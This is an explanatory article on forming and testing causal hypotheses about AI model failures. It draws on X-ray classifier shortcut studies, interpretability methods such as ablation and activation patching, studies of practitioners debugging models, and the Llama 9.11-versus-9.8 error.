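# How people form and test causal explanations of AI model failures

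## Why a pattern in a model's errors does not show its cause

A failure of an AI model is an output or action that its users or developers judge wrong or unwanted, such as a missed diagnosis, a false statement or an answer in the wrong language. People who want to prevent a failure need to know its cause, and they usually start by noticing that the errors occur together with some feature of the inputs or with certain numbers inside the model. Looking for such patterns without changing anything is correlational inspection. A causal hypothesis is the claim that changing a named factor would change how often the failure occurs. Researchers have proposed formal ways of stating these hypotheses, but an ordinary sentence is often enough to make one testable. The direct test is an intervention, which means changing the factor on purpose while holding everything else fixed as far as possible, and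 observing the result.

Medical researchers have long had to separate what accompanies a disease from what causes it. People who investigate AI models face the same problem, but they can run the same model on the same input as often as they like and change any number inside it. Chest X-ray classifiers are a good first example because the misleading pattern is visible to the naked eye.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

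In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient network in Indiana. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

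A classifier trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, when the researchers split the first test set by hospital, the classifier scored lower on each part than on the whole set, with 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

The difference in disease rates explains this. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. In the mixed data, most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient therefore have the sick patient from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the image and sorted only by hospital, and it scored 0.861.

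A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, and the tokens differed between sites. The network could also identify the hospital without the token, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished ward images from emergency department images without error. The researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one set of images was stored with its colours inverted.

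The hospital is a confounder, a third factor that produces both the observed feature and the outcome, so that they occur together without one causing the other. The hospital determines which token appears in the corner. It also affects the recorded rate of pneumonia, because most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and because the labelling rule for that hospital counted cases as positive more readily. Errors can also differ by hospital, since a classifier that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score will tend to produce false positives there and miss pneumonia at the NIH.

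Someone might see that a classifier errs more often on images with a "portable scanner" stamp and conclude that the stamp causes the errors. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented data | Errors on stamped images | Errors on unstamped images |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Hospital B | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Both together | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

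Across all the hospitals, stamped images have about twice the error rate of unstamped ones, but within each hospital the two rates are the same. Hospital A stamps most of its images, and the classifier makes more errors there for some other reason, so erasing the stamps would not reduce the errors.

Holding the hospital fixed in this way works only for a confounder that somebody has thought of and recorded. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation was that, without more detail about the patients, they could not tell which differences between the hospitals had biased the classifiers. They could still intervene on the training data, and they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the resulting classifier scored 0.739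 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. With those rates reversed, they were 0.849 and 0.683.

Unlike the original comparison, this supports the causal claim that a gap in disease rates between the training hospitals raises a classifier's score at those hospitals but not elsewhere. Whether the gap also makes the classifier worse elsewhere is less certain, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% interval around the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

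### COVID-19 and a perfect confounder

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected the disease on X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers to see what the classifiers relied on. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, combining 408 images from a public COVID-19 collection, gathered from figures in scientific publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

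Every positive image thus came from one source and every negative image from another. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in a 2021 news article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. Neither source contains both sick and healthy patients, so nobody can compare the two groups within a single source. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore propose that each institution supply both positive and negative images.

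DeGrave and colleagues found AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the training sources and between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. They found a similar drop with a second dataset, whose images all came from one region of Spain and which they had expected to be safer. Such a drop could have several causes. A large network might pick up accidental features that a simpler one would miss, so they trained simpler ones, but the gap remained. "Positive" might also have meant visible disease in one dataset and a positive laboratory test in the other. The gap persisted when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These tests left confounding as the best explanation but did not show which feature was responsible.

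To find possible causes, the researchers used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by an estimate of its influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the left-right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray. They measured the output in log odds, where 0 means even odds. The output for the negative image rose from −13.86, or about one chance in a million of COVID-19, to −0.01, almost exactly even. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%.

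Any edit might disturb a classifier, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and about four in the thousand raised the negative image's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to sit in positive images, had a similar effect, raising the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77. The edits show that markers and posture changed the output for these images, but not what share of all the classifiers' errors comes from either.

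Testing at a new hospital will not always expose a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in emergency room patients who have not yet been treated. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not trained on, so even the performance that carries over to a new hospital may depend partly on confounders. They inferred from these results, but did not measure, that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance.

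A dataset can also contain a shortcut that a model trained on it does not use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection, differ in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals show no such difference. A classifier trained on COVIDx could exploit this difference, but inspecting the data cannot show whether a particular classifier does.

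### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

At the level of observing, the question is whether two things go together. Are errors more frequent among stamped images? At the level of intervening, the question is what happens when somebody sets one of them: how frequent would errors be with every stamp erased? Pearl writes the act of setting as "do". Let h be the factor, h' the value that the investigator gives it, and Y a measure of the behaviour, for instance 1 when the failure occurs and 0 when it does not. The effect of the intervention is then

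E[Y | do(h = h')] − E[Y]

where E stands for the average over some stated set of inputs. In the invented table, E[Y] is 250 errors in 2,000 images, or 12.5%. If the hospital is the only confounder, erasing every stamp leaves 200 errors at hospital A and 50 at hospital B, which is 12.5% again. The effect is zero, even though the observed error rates of stamped and unstamped images differ by nine percentage points.

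A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, if a classifier got a patient's image wrong and the image had a stamp on it, would the classifier have been right without the stamp? Pearl's method is to infer from the actual case what else determined the outcome, change the one factor, and work out the result with those other circumstances held fixed. An average effect can't answer the question, because an intervention can help some cases, harm others and leave the average unchanged.

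Joshi and colleagues use refusals as their example. Suppose some activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input, predict whether it will refuse a harmful request. This does not show that the activations cause the refusal, since an earlier part of the network may cause both. If replacing the activations makes refusals more frequent, then the intervention affects refusals on the prompts tested. It may not do so on new prompts written to get round the model's training, and the activations may not be the only cause of refusals. The single-case question would be which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with.

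The last two levels are closer together for a computer program than in medicine, because an investigator can rerun the same prompt with one number changed. Joshi and colleagues still separate them, because changing a value and rerunning the prompt doesn't establish what else should stay fixed. They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In roughly half, readers could take the wording as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That figure is rough, because a language model did most of the rating under human supervision and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

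### The parts of a transformer

Editing an image or a prompt changes only the model's input. To intervene inside a language model, researchers need to know its parts, and nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the transformer as a running sum.

The text first becomes a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token's position that the rest of the network keeps adding to. The network is a stack of layers, from a handful to a hundred or more, and each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network).

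Attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, applies a fixed transformation to the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the token's own stream. In a sentence that begins "The report about the Impressionists", a head could bring information about "report" to the position where the model has to produce "has" or "have".

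An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. The outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron has its own output vector, which the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation.

After the last layer, a final matrix W turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way,

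logits = (embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × W

Because this is a sum, an investigator can multiply a single head's output by W to find how much that head adds directly to the score of, say, "has". This calculation leaves out indirect effects. Later layers take as input what earlier layers have added, so a head that adds little directly can still determine the answer through its effect on later layers. A component is any part that an investigator can change separately, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. The entries of the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, whereas activations differ from one input to the next.

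### Methods that observe and methods that intervene

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. It observes the model without changing it. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, a set of slides from 2026, stress that a model may not use the information a probe can decode. Joshi and colleagues describe a case with BERT, an early language model. Probes read parts of speech off its activations with over 97% accuracy, yet removing the information that such probes rely on barely affected the model's word predictions. The network that identified the hospital from an X-ray has the same limit. It proves that the image contains information about the hospital, but the experiment with altered disease rates was needed to show that pneumonia classifiers use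 that information.

Attribution estimates how much a component, or a part of the input, contributed to a particular output. A common version multiplies each number in the component or input by its gradient, which is how steeply the output would change if that number changed slightly. Saliency maps belong to this family. The estimate counts as observation because it comes from an unaltered run. Ferrando and colleagues note that popular input attribution methods can disagree with one another and can fail to respond to changes in the model. Some attribution methods instead delete a word and record how the output changes, which makes them interventions on the input.

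Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to the value it has on another input. If ablating an attention head makes an error disappear, the head had some effect on the error under that replacement. The choice of replacement matters because zero may be a value that later layers never receive in normal use.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The investigator saves the fifth layer's activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in", inserts it into the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer changes to "Rome".

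Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, or fixes some of them at a chosen value. Jin and Harrasse describe one way to get the vector, which is to take the difference between the average activations on questions that call for reasoning and those on questions that call for recall. If adding more of the vector produces more of a behaviour, the investigator can use it to control that behaviour, but this does not show that the unaltered model produces the behaviour through the same vector.

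Model editing changes selected weights so that the model answers targeted inputs differently, for instance by giving a new location for a monument. It is an intervention, like ablation, patching and steering, but the change persists in every later run until someone reverses it.

Investigators can also test a suspected cause using only the model's inputs and outputs. In a counterfactual prompt edit, they change one feature of the prompt, sample new answers, and compare how often the failure occurs. Swapping the markers between two X-rays was the same kind of test, applied to an image.

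### Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if inserting its activation produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity, and patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example, tests sufficiency. A component can have one property without the other. Suppose two heads each carry the name of the city to the end of the sentence. Patching either head changes the answer, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because if one is ablated the other still supplies the name. Conversely, if a model produces gibberish without a certain layer, that layer is necessary for every correct answer, but inserting its activation from another run won't necessarily produce any particular one.

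Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers often patch a component, see the output change, and describe the component as the mechanism behind the behaviour. The patch shows one way to produce the change but does not rule out others. Joshi and colleagues reserve "necessary" for claims about a specific input, which is stricter than the everyday experimental sense, and they endorse tests that restore an activation as well as tests that disrupt it.

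In the X-ray marker exchange, the positive image's original marker was not necessary for that image's diagnosis, and it was not quite sufficient to make the negative image positive. Without the marker, the positive image's predicted probability of being positive was still nearly 99%. Adding the marker to the negative image raised that probability greatly, but only to just under 50%.

Localisation is the claim that a behaviour or piece of knowledge depends on, or is stored in, particular components. A successful intervention on those components is not enough to support that claim. An ablation may stop a behaviour by damaging something most answers depend on, and a strong enough push on many different heads may alter the same answer. Researchers can test for this with a random control, applying the same intervention to randomly chosen components, just as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random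 patches of the X-ray. If the random choices change the behaviour as much as the selected ones do, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the selected components.

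## Studies of people looking for the cause of a failure

Someone has to suggest a cause worth testing before anyone can test it by rewriting a prompt or patching an activation. Researchers have studied this step by giving people an imperfect model and observing what they conclude. Some researchers planted the faults or checked the conclusions on further data, so they could count how often people were right. For *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Beekman (2026) instead recorded how eight practitioners worked as they examined a language model and thought aloud.

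### Symptoms, signs and failure patterns

Beekman takes his terms from medicine. A symptom is a mismatch between what a model did and what somebody expected. The model might ignore an instruction, repeat itself, refuse a harmless request or leave important names out of a summary. Anyone can notice a symptom by reading the inputs and outputs, and naming it makes no claim about the cause.

A sign shows up only in a test or measurement. For instance, the model's answer may change when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning, or an attribution method may attribute an answer mostly to irrelevant words. A failure pattern is a combination of symptoms and signs that recurs across inputs and suggests an explanation. Beekman's examples include relying on a shortcut, ignoring part of the input and giving nearly the same answer to every question. He treats failure patterns as hypotheses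 and offers no fixed rules for inferring a pattern from a symptom.

He illustrates the terms with a model that summarises documents. The summaries leave out key names, which is the symptom. An attribution method gives most of the weight to the opening sentences and very little to the later passages where the names occur, which is the sign. The practitioner suspects that the model uses position as a shortcut, and checks whether the symptom and sign also appear together with other documents.

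Finding heavy weight on the opening sentences again would make the suspicion more credible but would not rule out another explanation. Opening sentences often contain a document's main points, so a model that selected sentences by their content would also give them a lot of weight. The practitioner could separate the two explanations by moving the passage with the missing names to the top and checking whether the names now appear in the summary. Beekman's category of signs includes both interventions, such as rephrasing a question, and observations, such as an attribution score. He warns, however, that the weight an attention head gives to a word does not necessarily show the word's causal importance.

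He also separates what a model should know for its task from what it actually knows, a distinction he adapts from earlier work on diagnosis. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks an ability, that it has the ability but fails to use it in this case, or that it normally succeeds by relying on an unintended cue. Practitioners who record only that the model failed cannot tell which of these explanations to test.

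### What the practitioners did first

Beekman built a web-based toolkit around these terms and observed people using it between October 2025 and February 2026. The eight participants were machine learning engineers, data scientists or researchers with one to seven years in their roles. He gave them a fictional assignment involving a search service to help university students with scientific papers. Four participants examined a model that summarised papers, and the other four a model that rewrote them in simpler language. Each had about 30 minutes with the toolkit, which could run the model on a set of papers, score the outputs, apply attribution methods and show two runs side by side.

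Beekman chose models with reasonable but imperfect outputs and planted no fault in them, so there was no right diagnosis to find. The sessions show how the participants worked, but not how often their approach leads to the true cause.

Seven of the eight participants began with a baseline run, a first pass over the data before they tried to tune the model or explain its errors. "I first want to see if I can get some baseline results," one engineer said. Beekman calls this strategy universal in his abstract, but in his results chapter he describes the eighth participant as less systematic and unsure how to proceed. Five participants described running a few papers first to check that everything worked before running the full set. Three also looked for damaged text, such as encoding errors, which could cause bad outputs regardless of the model. The baseline also provides the expected outcome,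 E[Y], to compare with the outcome of any later intervention.

Before judging the model, all eight participants read individual outputs, compared their impressions with the scores, and used attribution or another diagnostic method if they were still unsure. One data scientist used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and said it had given them "the confirmation that the model was not really working well". The remark does not show whether any SHAP result would have changed this participant's mind. The same person came to suspect that the model understood meaning poorly and was close to guessing, which Beekman counts as an early hypothesis about a failure pattern.

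Six participants described comparing runs that differed in the prompt, the settings or the version of the model. One engineer said that small changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, can change a lot. The engineer would edit the prompt, run the model again and compare the outputs. This kind of counterfactual prompt edit supports a causal conclusion only if nothing else changed between the runs and the difference is larger than the variation between two runs with the same prompt. Participants asked for a display listing every difference in prompts and settings, which would help with the first condition, and one overlaying the two distributions of scores, which would help with the second.

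They also wanted to label individual outputs, but the toolkit could only label an entire run. Someone who suspects that a model ignores part of its input has to track which outputs show the problem in order to tell whether it recurs.

### What kept them from going deeper

Every participant described a plan with several rounds of testing and revising. None of them completed one full round.

One obstacle was interpreting the results. Six of the eight participants had to look up a definition, ask a question or consult a language model before they could continue. Even after learning what a score measured, they did not know what a low value implied about the model or which test to run next. The toolkit's division of its tests into "should-know" and "really-know" confused all eight, and one admitted, "I just clicked random stuff."

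The toolkit also lacked functions that participants needed for their plans. One participant wanted to change the prompt and rerun only the paper that had gone badly. Another wanted to clean up the data and try again, but could not see how within the toolkit. The toolkit ran one job at a time, and several participants cancelled long jobs to leave time for something else.

Beekman concludes that the participants knew how a deeper diagnosis would go but lacked the means to carry it out. The specific functions they asked for support this conclusion. Still, describing a plan is easier than following it. The participants also had only half an hour with an unfamiliar prototype and no training, so the study cannot separate the effect of the missing functions from everything else that slowed them down. In his limitations section, Beekman attributes the result to a combination of time pressure, the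 prototype and difficulties of interpretation.

The study had only eight participants, recruited through the supervisors' professional contacts, so it cannot show how common these habits are in the profession. Beekman also designed the toolkit and did most of the transcript analysis, and he acknowledges that he may have seen his intended workflow in what people did. Some of the habits match earlier fieldwork. He cites interviews with data scientists at a software company, who mostly read outputs by hand, ran small experiments and compared prompts. They knew of explanation methods but used them only occasionally.

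### Do explanations help people notice a planted fault?

To find out whether people reach the right conclusion, researchers need to know the fault in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faulty image classifiers and asked 54 people to judge them. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model had predicted, and saliency maps like those for the chest X-rays. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

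The maps came from three methods. The simplest shows the gradient for each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

One classifier had no planted fault, and its median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods in that order. The researchers trained another on photographs whose backgrounds they had replaced, so that it could recognise a breed by the scenery, and a third on wrong labels. They also reset the top layer of one network to random values, and in a further test they showed dogs of breeds the model had never learned.

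Participants rejected the model with wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected the reset network and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases they relied mainly on the predicted breed, which they could see was wrong, and rarely on the maps. They were less sure about the classifier that used backgrounds, with median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. For each method, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

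Adebayo and colleagues tested separately, without participants, whether the maps contained the information that people needed. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images in which every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When they then showed the network the backgrounds without the animals, it still gave the matching answer 97% of the time. This intervention established that the background was sufficient for the prediction. They also compared maps from 15 attribution methods with a reference map based on the background. By the more lenient of their two comparisons, the similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, so people looking at such a map could have found the fault.

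Wrong labels, by contrast, had little effect on the maps. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the same image with its correct label. The similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so it was sensible for a person to ignore the maps and look at the predictions. Some attribution methods also produced almost the same map after the researchers had reset a network's upper layers to random values, so a plausible map from one of these methods does not show that the network is intact.

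Another technique did better at finding wrong labels in a preliminary test. It ranked the training images by how strongly each one influenced the model's prediction for that same image. Someone working down the list would check about 11% of the training set, on average, to find a mislabelled example. Adebayo and colleagues say they would need much more evidence before recommending it.

Participants may have relied on predictions because of the task, as Adebayo and colleagues note. Many people can see that a model has mistaken a pug for a Great Pyrenees, but few could tell by eye that a chest X-ray classifier has missed a case of pneumonia. A model that uses a shortcut may also predict correctly on the test images, in which case its predictions would not reveal the problem. Participants judged whether to sell the model, so a low rating shows that they distrusted it, not that they had identified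 the cause.

### When data scientists trust their tools too much

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people with more experience building models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then planted these problems in a dataset from the 1994 United States census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists each received the data, a trained model, a tutorial and a tool for explaining the model's predictions.

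Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a user can plot how the prediction varies with age or working hours. The other five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees. The researchers' questions directed each participant to the relevant features.

| Planted or raised problem | What there was to notice | Participants who did, of 11 |
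|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38 in place of the true age for 10% of the higher earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate values | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two features with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 |
| Outdated data | A model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present | 10 |
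| Few examples to learn from | Possible improvements, judging from 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The missing ages show how a user can read an explanation correctly and still miss the cause. The model's predicted chance of a high income jumped at age 38 because Kaur and colleagues had entered the average age for a tenth of the people with high incomes. A plot of the model showed the jump accurately, but a user might then think of reasons why people earn more at 38. Seven of the eleven participants did not identify the problem, although one question was specifically about age and income. Participants did best on the outdated data, which ten of the eleven identified, but one question nearly gave that answer away by asking whether the model would work well on current data.

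Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Drawing on both parts of the study, they report that the tools sometimes helped people uncover problems, but few participants could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced a visualisation. Participants also tended to favour deploying a model despite having noticed something suspicious about it. This happened even when the researchers had altered the explanations so that they made no sense, although less often among the more experienced data scientists.

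This is measured evidence of people stopping too early. They saw a warning and were inclined to use the model without finding out what the warning meant. The participants in the dog study who recommended a classifier after seeing the wrong part of the image highlighted did something similar.

Participants did better with one of the two tools, but the cause is uncertain. The researchers could not run SHAP on the additive model in a reasonable time, so they used a different type of model with each tool. The two models had similar accuracy, 0.907 and 0.904, but a participant's difficulty could have come from either the tool or the model behind it.

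In Beekman's sessions, about six years later, most participants also had trouble interpreting what their tools produced, but they combined several kinds of evidence instead of settling for a single score or map. This doesn't necessarily mean practitioners have become more careful. His participants could read the summaries and judge them directly, and because he hadn't planted a fault, he couldn't measure whether they trusted the toolkit more than it deserved.

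### From a group of errors to a hypothesis

People often form a hypothesis by looking at several errors and asking what they have in common. Some algorithms help by searching a model's errors for groups of similar examples. An engineer testing a car's camera might receive a group of photographs in which the model missed a stop sign, see snow in many of them, and conclude that the model does badly in snow. If that is wrong, the company may waste money collecting snowy photographs, or even make the model worse in other conditions.

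Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often such conclusions are right. They trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs and examined its errors on five of them: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of images. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 groups from randomly chosen objects that the network had missed. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing how each had been made. For each group, they saw 20 images and described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly.

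The researchers then tested the descriptions on further images. For each description they calculated

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that fit the description

and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Because nobody had labelled the whole collection for features such as snow, they estimated the gap from samples. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to find likely images for each description, and then checked by eye which ones fitted. For 44 of the 180 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 suitable images and left them out.

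Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The algorithms can therefore help, but even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses the researchers could check were wrong.

A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. Earlier researchers had often judged a group useful if a person could find a description that fitted most of its images. The students' descriptions fitted about 13 of 20 images on average in the algorithms' groups, compared with 9 in the random groups. But of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from an algorithm, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the algorithms' groups.

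Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for errors and so leave out similar images that the model got right. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences. The model misses the giraffe in 20 of them, or 10%, and it also misses 10% of giraffes in photographs without fences. An algorithm that groups similar errors could put those 20 photographs together. Someone looking at the group would see only missed giraffes behind fences and could easily blame the fence, because the group would leave out the 180 photographs in which the model found the giraffe behind a fence.

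People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group. For the groups from the two algorithms, all three gave the same hypothesis only 25% of the time, and they gave three different hypotheses 30% of the time. More than one hypothesis could be correct, since a model can do badly on overlapping kinds of image, but an engineer working alone might pursue only one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could make use of the disagreement by discussing several hypotheses for each group.

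A hypothesis that passes their test can describe where a model fails without explaining why. All three students who saw one of the groups wrote that the model does badly on broccoli on pizza. If they are right, the pizza itself might cause the failures, or the broccoli might be harder to detect because the pieces are smaller or half covered in cheese. An investigator could paste the same piece of broccoli, at the same size, onto a pizza and onto an empty plate and compare how often the model detects it. Without such an intervention, the size of the pieces remains a possible confounder.

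The students could not test their ideas. Several wanted to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted other examples from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues observe that most existing tools retrieve more examples like those that already support a user's hypothesis. They propose retrieving examples that contradict it. In the invented case, these would be photographs in which the model detected a giraffe behind a fence.

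They expect such examples to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first idea. Their experiment did not measure that tendency, because the students wrote down one hypothesis for each group and could not choose what to look at next. Beekman's sessions are not conclusive either, because his participants never got as far as revising a hypothesis after testing it.

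## Why Llama said 9.11 is larger than 9.8: two explanations of one error

Few people in those studies tested a hypothesis, but two investigations of one small error did so by changing the model's internals. When users asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta released in 2024, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, it often answered 9.11. In October 2024 the research laboratory Transluce linked the error to neurons that respond to Bible verses. In August 2025 Gustavo Sandoval of New York University linked it to the format of the prompt and to attention heads in one layer. Both reported that the model did better after they intervened, but their explanations have almost nothing in common.

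### How Bible verses became a suspect

Transluce's investigation is a worked example in *Monitor*, a technical demonstration by Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024). The Monitor program shows which of Llama's neurons are active on a piece of text and describes what each one usually responds to. These descriptions come from a companion project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe every neuron in Llama. They report that its descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Even a good description covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron then affects the answer.

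Llama has about 459,000 neurons, so Monitor also uses a language model to group active neurons with related descriptions and flag groups that seem out of place. Meng and colleagues began with the neurons most active on the question about 9.8 and 9.11. The groups that stood out concerned the attacks of 11 September and gravity. Americans write that date as 9/11, and a falling object accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared.

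A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer, so the researchers turned to attribution. They scored each neuron by

activation × gradient of the log-probability of the output

A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0 scores 0, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. If the log-probability changed linearly with the neuron's activation, the score would equal the drop in log-probability from setting the neuron to zero. In a real network, the score only estimates that drop.

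Ranking neurons by attribution also turned up neurons for Bible verses. Unlike the gravity neurons, these suggested a reason for this particular mistake. In the Bible, 9:11 comes after 9:8, so a model that treated the numbers as verse references would put 9.11 higher. The causal hypothesis was that Llama would compare numbers correctly more often if these neurons stopped contributing.

### Zeroing 500 neurons

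Meng and colleagues tested this by ablation. They set 500 neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 1,280 comparisons, then did the same with neurons chosen at random.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy on 1,280 comparisons |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set of suspected neurons | 77% or 79% (the page gives both) |

The random-control rows make it unlikely that the rise to 76% happened only because almost any damage of this size helps Llama compare numbers. The error rate fell by nearly half, from 45% to 24%, but these neurons do not account for the many errors that remained.

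Whether 54% and 57% really differ from 55% depends on the sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that somebody could have asked. For answers that are either right or wrong, with accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/1,280) = 0.0139

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 52.3% to 57.7%. All the random results fall inside it, and 76% lies far outside. The two figures for the combined set are close enough to 76% that chance could explain the gap, so the argument does not depend on which is correct.

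The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but a model that compares 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly will probably get 9.8 and 9.12 wrong too. If ten questions always have the same result, they provide only as much information as one. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions, which made it between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large on three real tests. The largest of those factors would widen the baseline interval to about 47% to 63%. The random results would be even less remarkable, and 76% would still be well outside the interval.

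When two conditions use the same questions, Miller advises comparing the answers question by question, which usually gives a smaller error. This comparison would also show how many correct answers the ablation made wrong. A rise from 55% to 76% is a net gain of about 269 correct answers. The ablation could have corrected 269 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 400 and made 131 wrong. The second result would suggest that the ablation did something much cruder than remove one confusion.

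The random control also has a weakness. Most of Llama's neurons probably do little on any given question about numbers, so 500 random ones are a weak baseline for 500 selected with the help of attribution. A stricter control would use random neurons that are about as active as the selected ones and affect the output about as much.

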